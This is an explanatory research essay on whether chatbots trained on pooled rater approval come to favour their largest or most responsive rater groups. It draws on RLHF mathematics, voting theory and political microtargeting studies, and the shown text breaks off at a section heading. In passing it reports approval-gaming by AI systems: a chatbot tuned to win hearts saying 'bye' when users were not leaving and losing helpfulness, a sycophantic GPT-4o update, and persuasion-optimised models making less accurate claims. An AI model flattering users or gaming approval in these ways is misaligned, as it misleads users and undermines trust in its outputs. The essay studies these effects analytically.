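# Do AI systems trained on pooled approval learn to court their largest or most responsive groups of raters?

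## How many people's ratings become one training target

Pooled approval is a single score that combines ratings, votes or clicks from many people without regard to who gave them. Chatbot developers use such scores to train their models, social media companies use them to choose what appears in a feed, and public leaderboards use them to rank language models. Anyone who contributes to the score is a rater, paid or not. Raters often disagree about what a good answer looks like, so a system tuned to raise their combined score might come to suit some of them at the expense of others.

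### Where the approval comes from

Chatbot developers commonly pay people to compare answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose training recipe became standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and had them rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and to save money, OpenAI sent most comparisons to only one contractor each.

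Users of a released chatbot also rate its answers without pay, though few do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand on Meta's AI assistant received a heart. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to several other training signals. OpenAI also looks at aggregate thumbs ratings when it tests a new version on a small number of users.

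Leaderboard votes come from volunteers. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. The site's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), came with a dataset of 100,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above 3 million. The ranking can also influence development before a model is public, because Arena lets companies test several variants anonymously, see the results in private and release whichever variant voters liked best.

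User behaviour can also serve as a rating. Recommenders have long relied on clicks, views and likes, and chatbot makers use equivalent signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Meta judged each new version by a week-long A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new model and compares averages. One of the two averages was total engagement per active user, which a heavy user affects more than a light one does.

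### One comparison, step by step

Such judgments usually change a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate it with a comparison from PRISM, a public collection of ratings by about 1,500 people. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a current source. The rater preferred the second answer.

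Before any comparison enters the process, the developer trains the chatbot to imitate good answers that people have written. This gives a starting model. The comparisons then go into a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, standing for how much raters would like that answer. Raters never supply such numbers, so the developer has to infer them from choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, makes the link:

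P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, r(x, A) is the reward model's score for answer A to that prompt, and exp is the exponential function. The left side is the probability that a rater picks A over B. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns any gap in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 0.85 gives 70%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps.

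Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the raters' choices. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), which is large when the reward model scores the loser well above the winner. In the PRISM example, the adjustment widens the gap between the scores of the Ramaphosa answer and the Zuma answer. Because the reward model is a large language model with a different final layer, the adjustment can also change scores on other prompts. It might raise the scores of correct answers, of answers that advise checking a source, or both.

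In the last stage the human raters are absent. The chatbot produces answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this can push the chatbot toward odd text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), which grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The quantity to maximize becomes

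average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(new model, starting model)

where y is an answer that the new model produces and τ sets how much drift costs. This problem has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give: the best new model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/τ), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With a large τ the chatbot barely moves. With a small τ, modest differences in score become large differences in behaviour.

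A reward model's score is still a prediction of approval, and the two can part. In the twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot, the reward model preferred the new answers to the old ones on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, an unusually high figure, while engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues blamed overfitting and afterwards aimed for reward-model win rates near 60%. (A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model or answer wins.)

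Leaderboards use the same formula without reinforcement learning. Each language model gets one score for all prompts, and on Arena's scale a 400-point lead means the odds are about ten to one that a voter prefers the higher-scoring model (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*).

### Where the rater drops out

The Bradley-Terry formula, as RLHF uses it, has symbols for the prompt and each answer but none for the person choosing. This assumes, as Liu and colleagues point out, that all annotators share one underlying way of judging. Raters' identities are lost when the developer combines everyone's comparisons into one dataset to fit r. At Meta, for instance, Nie and colleagues list the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation so far as the context for their reward models, but not the rater's identity. The vote records that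 Arena has released include the language and time of each vote but not the voter's identity.

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 70 choose A. All 100 might find the two nearly equal and lean slightly toward A, or 70 might firmly want A and 30 just as firmly want B. Both cases produce the same dataset, with 70 wins for A and 30 for B, and the same fitted gap of about 0.85. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the optimized model gives A 70% of the time when τ is 1, matching the vote, and nearly 99% of the time when τ is 0.2. The 99% rate is harmless if all 100 people hardly care which answer they get, but in the divided population it means 30 people almost never get the answer they want.

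*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of information hidden context, meaning that it affects the rating but is not an input to the reward model. The paper's example is a hypothetical college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training reduces how often the chatbot mentions it. Poorer students lose a great deal from this, for a small gain to the majority. The paper also proves that standard reward-model training ranks answers the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule.

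How much the missing identity matters depends on whether raters differ in stable ways, and the evidence is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the unfamiliar group against 72.4% for contractors in the training set, so the contractors had much in common, but they were few and had all passed the same screening test. Some disagreement is noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators have no settled opinion to report. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. At Meta, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training on one randomly chosen verdict per pair barely improved a reward model's predictions of single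 verdicts (from 59.0% to 60.2%), but its accuracy on unanimous pairs rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Pooling can apparently recover what people agree on, but this result does not show what happens to pairs on which they split into camps.

Some differences in raters' scores reflect how they use the scale rather than what they prefer. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, points out that some PRISM raters use the whole 0–100 scale while others use only part of it, so a pooled model fits an average rater who matches no actual person. Correcting for each rater's habits reduced the error in predicted scores by 8.6% but did not change the ordering of answers. Age, region, education and politics did not reliably predict those habits, and gender did so only weakly, which is a reason not to assume that the groups that matter are demographic. A rater subgroup, or bloc, is a set of raters whose preferences are more similar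 to each other's than to everyone else's. Its members need not share a background or coordinate.

Dropping the rater's identity also doesn't stop the finished system from telling users apart, because prompts carry clues such as the language they are written in. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts, and that the chatbot often replied to them in English. Extra comparisons and new training examples cut these English replies from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. The bias may just as easily have come from a shortage of Hindi data as from raters' preferences, but the repair shows that a model trained on pooled ratings can still behave differently toward different people.

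### Four ways for the score to rise

Here, a system courts a group of raters if optimizing a pooled score moves its behaviour toward what that group prefers because of the group's influence on the score. The group with the most influence is the dominant subgroup. It may be the largest, but a smaller group can dominate if its members submit more of the ratings or if their ratings shift more when the system's behaviour changes. A rising score alone does not show that a system is courting a group, because at least four different changes can raise it.

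In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot, "Would closing our high street to cars hurt the shops?" Of 100 raters, 70 drive to the shops and 30 walk or take the bus. After a round of training, raters prefer the new answer to the old one 64% of the time. The table lists four histories that fit this figure.

| Reading | The new answer | Drivers who prefer it | Others who prefer it | Evidence it would need |
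|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement for everyone | Replaces a false claim about shop closures with a correct one | 64% | 64% | Gains in every group, and a check of quality that does not depend on approval |
| Majority tilt | Dwells on lost parking and omits customers who come on foot, whoever asks | 82% | 22% | Separate results for each group, with one gaining and another losing |
| Flattery of every user | Keeps the old content and opens with praise for a thoughtful question | 64% | 64% | Higher approval while accuracy or usefulness stays flat or falls |
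| Targeting | Stresses parking if the user mentions a car, and foot traffic if the user mentions a bus | 64% | 64% | A different answer when only the cue in the prompt changes |

Separate results by group reveal the majority tilt, but the other three histories have identical numbers. Targeting is not always bad. A bus timetable is more useful to someone who takes the bus, whereas the effect on the shops is the same whoever asks. Targeting can also be hard to distinguish from flattery. A chatbot that agrees with whatever opinion a user states is engaging in flattery, even though its answers differ, because it follows the same rule for everyone. It is targeting when it infers a user's group from some cue and adjusts its answer to suit that group's tastes.

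Any of these readings also needs evidence that the pooled score caused the change. The text a chatbot first learned from may have led it to favour drivers before anyone rated it. Comparing the model before and after optimization helps, but a stronger test is to change the mix of raters and see whether the model's behaviour shifts accordingly.

"Learn to court" describes what optimization selects and implies no intention. If answers that dwell on parking score higher, training makes them more likely, whether or not the system represents drivers as a group. Heart reactions at Meta are a simple example. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, since people tend to leave one when a chat ends. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and gave it weight alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, their most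 strongly optimized version raised the rate of hearts by 28%. It also used "bye" in 2.8% of responses, up from 0.7%, sometimes when the user was not leaving, and its tone became more cheerful.

This looks like flattery of every user, and it came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. But the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the kinds of conversation in which users had already given the most hearts. The same figures would also fit a model that had come to favor people who use the chatbot for company over people who want a question answered. Han and colleagues divided their results by type of conversation, but choosing between the two explanations would require results divided by type of user.

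## Whom vote-seeking candidates court, according to electoral theory

Economists have long studied candidates who need the approval of voters who want different things, mostly using models in which candidates care only about winning. In these models, which voters a candidate favours depends on how finely candidates can divide benefits, how easily each group of voters changes sides, how votes are counted, and whether candidates can tell different voters different things.

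### One policy for everyone

*Political Economics II* (Persson, 2020) describes the simplest case, in which two candidates each commit to a level of public spending. Everyone votes, and the candidate with more votes wins. A single tax rate pays for services that everyone shares equally, so richer voters pay more for the same services and want less of them. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ranked by how much spending they want. A candidate who promises exactly that voter's preferred level beats a rival who promises more, because the median voter and everyone who wants less spending form a majority, and beats a rival who promises less, because the median voter and everyone who wants more do too. Both candidates therefore promise the level the median voter wants.

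A group's power here comes from its size. If more than half of the voters want the same level of spending, they get it, however much the others lose. Because the median income is usually below the average, a majority wants more spending than would maximize everyone's combined welfare.

The argument fails once candidates can divide benefits among groups. Suppose three equally large groups share 90 units of spending. A split of 45, 45 and 0 loses to 60, 0 and 30, which the first and third groups prefer. That split loses to 0, 30 and 60, which the second and third groups prefer, and which itself loses to the original split. Every platform loses to some other platform, so the model gives no prediction. Persson points out that most real policies can favour particular groups in this way, and that early theorists thought the problem was fatal.

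### Groups weighted by their swing voters

The cycle arises because a slightly better offer wins over a whole group at once. But real voters in the same group differ in their party loyalties and personal likes, so a better offer wins over only some of them. Economists call models that include these differences probabilistic voting. *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1987) applies this approach to redistribution and shows that a stable outcome exists if party preferences vary enough.

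In Persson's version, a voter in group J compares the welfare that candidates A and B offer the group, W_J(A) and W_J(B). The voter chooses A if

W_J(A) − W_J(B) > s + d

where s is the voter's own leaning toward B, and d is a shift toward B across the whole electorate, after a scandal for example. Candidates commit to their platforms before they know d. Within group J, the leanings s spread evenly around zero with density φ_J. The density is the share of the group that changes sides for each extra unit of welfare, so it is high where many voters are close to undecided. As long as no group votes unanimously, A's share of group J is

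1/2 + φ_J × [W_J(A) − W_J(B) − d]

Multiplying by n_J, the group's share of the electorate, and adding up the groups shows that A wins if

sum of n_J φ_J [W_J(A) − W_J(B)] > d × sum of n_J φ_J

A cannot influence d or B's platform, so A maximizes the sum of n_J φ_J W_J(A), which is total welfare with each group weighted by its size times its density of swing voters. B faces the same problem and chooses the same platform.

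Suppose one group has 60% of the voters and a density of 0.5, and another has 40% and a density of 1.5. Their weights are 0.30 and 0.60, so candidates court the smaller group. If a policy would raise the welfare of everyone in the larger group by 0.1 and lower it by 0.1 for everyone in the smaller one, a candidate who adopted it would gain the votes of 3% of the electorate and lose those of 6%. Both candidates would therefore reject the policy, even though it would help more people than it would hurt.

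Each group's weight is also multiplied by the share of its members who vote and know about the proposal, since people who stay at home or never hear of a proposal cannot reward it. If 80% of the larger group votes and only 40% of the smaller one, both weights come to 0.24 and the smaller group loses its advantage. The welfare at stake multiplies the weight too, so a group with a lot to gain or lose from a policy has more influence on it.

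Group size stops mattering, however, when candidates can set spending per head separately for each group. A large group offers more votes but costs proportionately more to please, and the two effects cancel. In the example, the average density is 0.9. Candidates spend on members of the smaller group until another euro is worth only €0.60 to the person who gets it (0.9/1.5), but they stop spending on the larger group when another euro would still be worth €1.80 (0.9/0.5).

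### Swing groups and core supporters

Parties often reward loyal supporters, which seems to contradict this result. Dixit and Londregan account for both patterns with one model in *The Determinants of Success of Special Interests in Redistributive Politics*. Voters in the model weigh their attachment to a party against what it offers them. If the two parties are equally good at delivering benefits to every group, both court the groups that respond most. If each party is better at delivering to its own supporters, perhaps because it knows what they need, it may favour them instead.

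Suppose each unit of benefit wins 1.5 votes in a swing group and 1 vote among a party's own supporters. If the party wastes half of its spending on the swing group but only a tenth of its spending on supporters, 100 units of spending win 75 votes from the swing group or 90 from supporters. But Dixit and Londregan find that a party sometimes does best to tax its core supporters and spend the money on winning over other people.

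### How the counting rule changes the incentive

With more than two candidates, the form of the ballot affects how widely a candidate needs to appeal. *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (Myerson, 1993) isolates this effect by making all voters alike, so that any favouritism comes from the competition itself. Each candidate can promise an average of one unit per voter and chooses how unequally to distribute it. Voters rank the candidates by how much each promises them, and a rank-scoring rule turns each ranking into points. Plurality voting gives one point for first place and none for any other, while the Borda count gives evenly spaced points, from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

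In equilibrium, the points a promise is expected to earn must rise in proportion to its cost, or candidates would gain by moving money from some voters to others. With five candidates and plurality voting, the largest promises therefore reach 5 units, while half the voters are offered less than a third of a unit. Under the Borda count, offers are spread evenly between 0 and 2 units, however many candidates run. Myerson found the most unequal promises under rules that can guarantee minorities representation in multi-seat elections.

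*Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) reduces the comparison to a threshold derived by the political scientist Gary Cox. This threshold is the largest bloc of voters that every candidate can ignore, and it equals the average number of points per rank. For example, if four candidates side with the majority and a fifth sides with a minority bloc, each member of the bloc gives the fifth candidate one point and all other voters give that candidate none. The fifth candidate's average score per voter then equals the bloc's share of the electorate, so siding with the bloc can win only if that share exceeds the average score of all five candidates.

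The same threshold governs whether candidates promise narrow favours or public goods. Suppose a budget could either give every voter one euro or pay for a public good that benefits everyone equally. All the candidates will promise the public good only if its value to each voter exceeds one euro divided by the threshold.

| Rule, with five candidates | Points from first to last place | Largest bloc that all can ignore | Value per voter that a public good must exceed |
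|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: vote for one | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20% | €5.00 |
| Borda count | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 50% | €2.00 |
| Negative voting: vote against one | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 80% | €1.25 |

Under negative voting, even a majority can end up with no candidate who represents its views, because candidates avoid standing out as the one to vote against. Plurality voting can instead reward candidates for courting a small group. In Brazil's legislative elections, for example, a voter names one candidate from a party's list, and candidates build narrow personal followings with little regard for the party's other voters. Myerson expects less of this under approval voting, which lets people support as many candidates as they like. The threshold for approval voting is 50%, the same as for the Borda count.

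Standard reward-model training ranks answers as a Borda count does, so it belongs with the rules that favour broad appeal. But under a 50% threshold, all candidates can still ignore a group with 40% of the vote.

### Different messages for different voters

Microtargeting means using data about individuals to send each group its own message. Bizzotto and Solow (2019), in *Electoral Competition with Strategic Disclosure*, asked whether it changes what candidates propose as well as how they advertise it. In their model, the electorate has N equal groups. Each candidate promises either no project or a project for one group, which is worth u to each member of that group and costs everyone else d. Every project is wasteful because its total cost exceeds its benefit, or (N − 1)d > u. Some voters know the candidates' full platforms. The others learn only one true statement from each candidate, such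 as that the candidate will build a harbour or will not build a stadium.

If everyone hears the same fact, a candidate gains nothing by promising a wasteful harbour, because everyone who would pay for it also hears about it. With separate messages, the candidate can promise the harbour, mention it only in the harbour town, and tell everyone else about projects that the platform leaves out. Only fully informed voters then hold the waste against the candidate.

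Every equilibrium is inefficient if the share of informed voters is below (u − d)/((N − 2)d), and every equilibrium is efficient if that share is above (u + d)/(Nd). With ten groups (N = 10), a benefit of u = 3 and a cost of d = 1, those limits are 25% and 40%. Between them, an equilibrium can be either efficient or inefficient.

Candidates keep wasteful projects in their platforms partly because voters suspect that other groups have been promised projects too. If a candidate drops the harbour, the harbour town stops supporting the candidate. Voters elsewhere hear only that the candidate will not build one particular project, and assume that another group has been promised one. With only two groups the problem disappears, because a candidate can show each group that the other's project has been dropped. Letting candidates reveal each other's promises makes an efficient outcome possible but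 does not guarantee it.

Schipper and Woo (2018), in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, reach the opposite result. Their candidates have fixed positions on many issues and can be vague or silent about them, but cannot lie. For any given voter, one of the two candidates gains by revealing the facts, so competition leads candidates to reveal them, and the election has the same outcome as if everyone were fully informed. This can fail if competition is weak or if voters do not reason well about what they hear. Bizzotto and Solow attribute the disagreement to the messages candidates can send. In their model, a candidate can disclose only one position to each voter, which is too little to prove that the platform contains no favours for someone else.

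When only one side targets voters, it can mislead them even with true statements. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2024) gives the example of a challenger whose policy could lie anywhere from −1 (left) to 1 (right), with current policy at 0. The challenger needs both left-wing and right-wing voters, who would never both support the challenger if they had the same information. The campaign tells the left that the challenger's policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, and tells the right that it is between −0.4 and 0.8. Both groups vote for the challenger whenever both statements are true, so the challenger wins 30% of the time instead of never. Publishing all the advertisements would remove the advantage.

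A candidate may even do best to target an opponent's supporters. In *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, Eldar and Hidir (2025) assume that voting takes effort and that political content makes people reconsider their views. In their worked example, sending content to a supporter of either side lowers that person's chance of voting by about 1%, so a campaign does better to send it to its opponent's supporters than to its own.

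### Experiments on targeted persuasion

These theories matter in practice only if tailored messages work better than general ones. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), described by MIT News in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first measured how video advertisements about universal basic income or a US citizenship bill affected a sample of over 23,000 people, including a control group. Then they assigned more than 5,000 other people to a control group, the best advertisement overall, a random one, or one that a machine-learning model chose for them. Choosing advertisements by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best one. Using several characteristics added no further benefit, and the benefit of targeting differed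 considerably between the two policies.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on four political issues and tested them on 8,587 people. GPT-4 tailored some messages using up to nine facts about the reader. Tailored messages shifted opinion by 4.83 percentage points and general ones by 6.20, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.226). Messages tailored to the wrong sort of person shifted it by 3.12 points. Tailored messages did significantly worse than general ones on two issues, sanctions against China and support for NATO.

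Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that good arguments may appeal to most people, or that GPT-4 may have modeled each group's beliefs inaccurately. They also suggest that RLHF may have reduced each group to its most common opinion, leading GPT-4 to write for stereotypes.

Tappin and colleagues chose messages using evidence of how similar people had reacted, whereas GPT-4, in the other experiment, had only a description of the reader. A system trained on ratings also learns from reactions, so it might tailor messages more successfully than GPT-4 did.

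*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that situation. Its experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 issues. In one condition, a reward model used each person's views, age, politics and other details to predict which reply would change their mind most. Across all the methods tested, personalization added only 0.43 percentage points on average and never more than 1. With a basic instruction to be persuasive, the chatbots moved opinion by 8.34 points.

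Other changes had larger effects. Choosing replies with a reward model made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, and telling models to emphasize facts and evidence made them 2.29 points more persuasive than the basic instruction did. Both changes led models to make more factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Optimizing for persuasion thus mainly led models to make more claims to everyone, and adapting those claims to each person added little.

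Most later work, though not all, also finds that tailoring helps little. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for microtargeted messages over a generic one. In donation experiments, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse.

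*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* reports a small benefit from matching advertisements to personality, equivalent to persuading about 2,490 more people per 100,000. The study measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, which is closer to a rating than to a change of opinion.

Language models can persuade very effectively without targeting. In experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the models were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, largely because they supplied more information faster (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026). After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

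A chatbot has fewer chances to argue in everyday use than in a conversation meant to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

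Nearly all these experiments measure whether people move toward a position someone else chose. But a chatbot can earn a good rating without changing anyone's mind, for instance by agreeing with the user. Weak results for targeted persuasion therefore do not rule out a large effect of targeting on approval.

### From elections to AI training

Probabilistic voting applies more readily to AI training than the median-voter model does, because the median-voter result depends on a rival who exploits any move away from the middle. In probabilistic voting, B's platform is a separate term in the condition for A to win, so A's best platform is the same whatever B proposes. A developer who trains a single chatbot on pooled approval maximizes a similar sum, even without a competitor. The most influential groups are large, submit many ratings or change their ratings readily. In the Bradley-Terry model,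 raters who are nearly indifferent between two answers change their ratings most readily.

| In an election | In AI training | Where the parallel breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The version of the system that a developer is training or considering for release | A candidate plans ahead, while training reinforces whatever scored well |
| Voter | Rater | Paid raters may never use the product, and most users never rate it |
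| Platform | The system's behaviour across all prompts | No candidate announces it in advance, and it has no fixed budget to divide |
| Density of swing voters | How far a group's ratings move when behaviour changes | Some people use more of a rating scale, which can look like responsiveness |
| Turnout | How many ratings a group submits | Each voter counts once, but one person can submit many ratings |
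| Message | The answer that one user sees | An advertisement describes a policy, while an answer is itself what the user gets |

Money spent on one group is unavailable to another, but a chatbot has no budget to divide, so it can give drivers and bus passengers different answers without taking anything from either. Groups do conflict over behaviour they share, such as the default tone or the reply to a prompt that gives no clue about the user. Group size matters for that shared behaviour, as it does for public services that everyone receives equally. Where the chatbot can tell users apart, it can also suit a small group.

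Persson shows that candidates who care about policy as well as winning stop short of the vote-maximizing platform when the result is uncertain, because a small step back toward their own views barely reduces their chance of winning. Developers can get a similar effect with the KL penalty in RLHF, which keeps the chatbot near its starting model even when moving further would raise the score.

Private chatbot answers raise the same difficulty as private advertisements, because a rater sees only one conversation and cannot mark a chatbot down for what it tells other people. An outside audit can compare answers. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project (2026) had 160 Americans put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections, with memory of past conversations on and off. In preliminary results, turning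 memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate, and the slant seemed to come from what it emphasized. The audit did not test whether training on approval caused this small difference in behaviour toward different users. The slant may also have arisen because the stored conversations showed which issues each user cared about.

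## A reward model fitted to groups that disagree

A reward model gives each answer a single score, even when groups of raters want different answers. Which group the scores favor depends on how training turns the raters' choices into scores. The effect on users then depends on how strongly the developer trains the chatbot to get high scores.

### What the pooled score measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the average chance that a random rater prefers it to another possible answer. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair of answers comes up equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

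The result follows from how Bradley-Terry training settles. It stops adjusting an answer's score only when the formula predicts as many wins for that answer as raters actually gave it. For an answer A, with the sums running over every possible answer X, this means

sum of σ(r(A) − r(X)) = sum of P(A beats X)

where each answer counts as winning half the time against itself. The right side is higher for answers with a higher Borda count. The left side is the same function for every answer and increases with r(A), so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

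With only two answers, the Borda count is equivalent to a majority vote, which ignores how strongly raters feel. In the college admissions example, suppose that 80% of the chatbot's customers are well off. Mentioning the Pell Grant makes the answer 1 unit less useful to each of them and 10 units more useful to each of the others. This adds 1.2 units per student on average, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons, so the reward model gives it the lower score. If students had rated usefulness in numbers, a model fitted to the average rating would have favoured mentioning the grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues note that averaging can let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

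A better analysis of the same comparisons would not solve the problem, because no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example of two populations. In the first, half the raters gain 3 units from answer B instead of A and the other half lose 1. In the second, half gain 1 unit and the other half lose 3. Answer B is better on average for the first population and worse for the second, but both split their votes evenly.

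If raters differ only through random variation that is similar for every answer, the pooled ranking usually matches the ranking by average usefulness. The two rankings can differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, as it is with the Pell Grant.

### Why the majority's favourite can lose

A ranking by Borda count does not always favour the majority. Suppose 100 raters compare four answers to the earlier question about closing a high street to cars. Answer A stresses lost parking, B stresses customers who come on foot, C covers both, and D avoids the question. Sixty raters drive and rank the answers A, C, B, D. The other 40 rank them B, C, D, A.

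| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lost parking | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: customers on foot | 40% | – | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| C: both | 40% | 60% | – | 100% | 67% |
| D: avoids the question | 40% | 0% | 0% | – | 13% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but C has the highest average and so gets the highest score. The 40 raters who don't drive prefer an evasive answer to A, which lowers A's average more than being the drivers' first choice raises it.

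The compromise seems reasonable in this case, but it won't always be. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which 60% of raters prefer one answer to both of the others. That answer is also the most useful on average, at 6 units, but a safer answer worth 2.8 units has a higher Borda count.

The result also depends on which answers raters see. Without D in the comparisons, A would average 60%, C 50% and B 40%, so A would win. Nobody ranks D first, but including it or leaving it out determines whether training favours the drivers' answer or the compromise. Developers usually have raters compare answers that a chatbot has produced, so a change in its typical weak answers could change which good answer wins, even if the raters stay the same.

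Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled training shares this known weakness of the Borda count. The drivers like A best and the evasive answer D least, but suppose 25 of the 60 pretend to prefer D to both B and C. C's average then falls to 58%, A's stays at 60%, and A wins.

To do this deliberately, they would need to know roughly how everyone else votes. A contractor who sees a few scattered comparisons is unlikely to know that, and may never use the finished chatbot. Frequent voters on a public leaderboard who want a particular model to win have more reason to try, although Arena's anonymous voting makes it harder.

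Real reward models may not follow the Borda count exactly, because they cannot score every answer independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models that score each answer by adding up a fixed list of features, each with an adjustable weight. Changing a feature's weight to raise one answer's score also changes the scores of other answers with that feature. They proved that standard training can then rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. It can also fail to produce the majority's ranking, even when the model can represent that ranking and every pair is compared equally often.

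The Borda count never overrides a unanimous preference, so the errors that Ge and colleagues found come from the model's limited flexibility. Training the features as well as the weights gives the model more flexibility. The Borda result is therefore best read as describing the target of pooled training, which a particular reward model may miss.

### When a smaller group outweighs a larger one

So far, each rater has had a fixed ranking and has always followed it. Real raters are less predictable, and some groups follow their preferences more reliably than others. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model this, which gives each rater a number for how closely their choices track what they value. Applied to a whole group g, the chance that one of its members picks A over B becomes

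σ(s_g × Δ_g)

where Δ_g is how much more the group values A than B, and s_g is its sensitivity. With a sensitivity of zero, members choose at random. With a very high sensitivity, they almost always pick the answer they value more.

If group g supplies a share n_g of the votes, the total share of votes for A is the sum of n_g σ(s_g Δ_g). Near zero, σ(z) is approximately 1/2 + z/4. When the groups are close to indifferent, A's share is therefore about

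1/2 + 1/4 × (sum of n_g s_g Δ_g)

A group's influence is its share of the votes multiplied by its sensitivity. This has the same form as the swing-voter formula, with s_g/4 in place of the density of swing voters.

Suppose 70% of raters have a sensitivity of 1 and value A 0.2 more than B. The other 30% have a sensitivity of 3 and value B 0.2 more than A. The larger group contributes 0.7 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.14 in A's favour, and the smaller group contributes 0.3 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.18 in B's. The exact formula gives A 49.1% of the votes, so the reward model scores B higher even though 70% of raters value A more.

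The smaller group loses this advantage when preferences are stronger. If both groups' preferences grow from 0.2 to 2, nearly all members of each group vote the same way, and A gets about 62% of the votes. With these numbers, the majority wins once the gap in value exceeds about 0.7. When nearly everyone has a firm view, the group with more votes wins, so sensitivity matters most for small differences, such as tone or length, where many raters could choose either way.

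A group can have high sensitivity without having more at stake. The formula contains only the product of s_g and Δ_g, so we cannot tell from choices between two answers whether people care a great deal or care a little but judge carefully. A group that needs a particular answer but rates carelessly will have less influence than one would expect from its size.

Consistent raters can hold different opinions from inconsistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues studied 100 people who rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average. If the same held when raters compared answers, people who worry more about harm would have extra influence on the pooled score. The link may be partly an artifact, because someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has less room to be inconsistent. Demographic, political and psychological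 characteristics explained little or none of the difference in consistency, so a developer could not correct for it simply by balancing the ages or politics of its raters.

### How optimization enlarges a small lead

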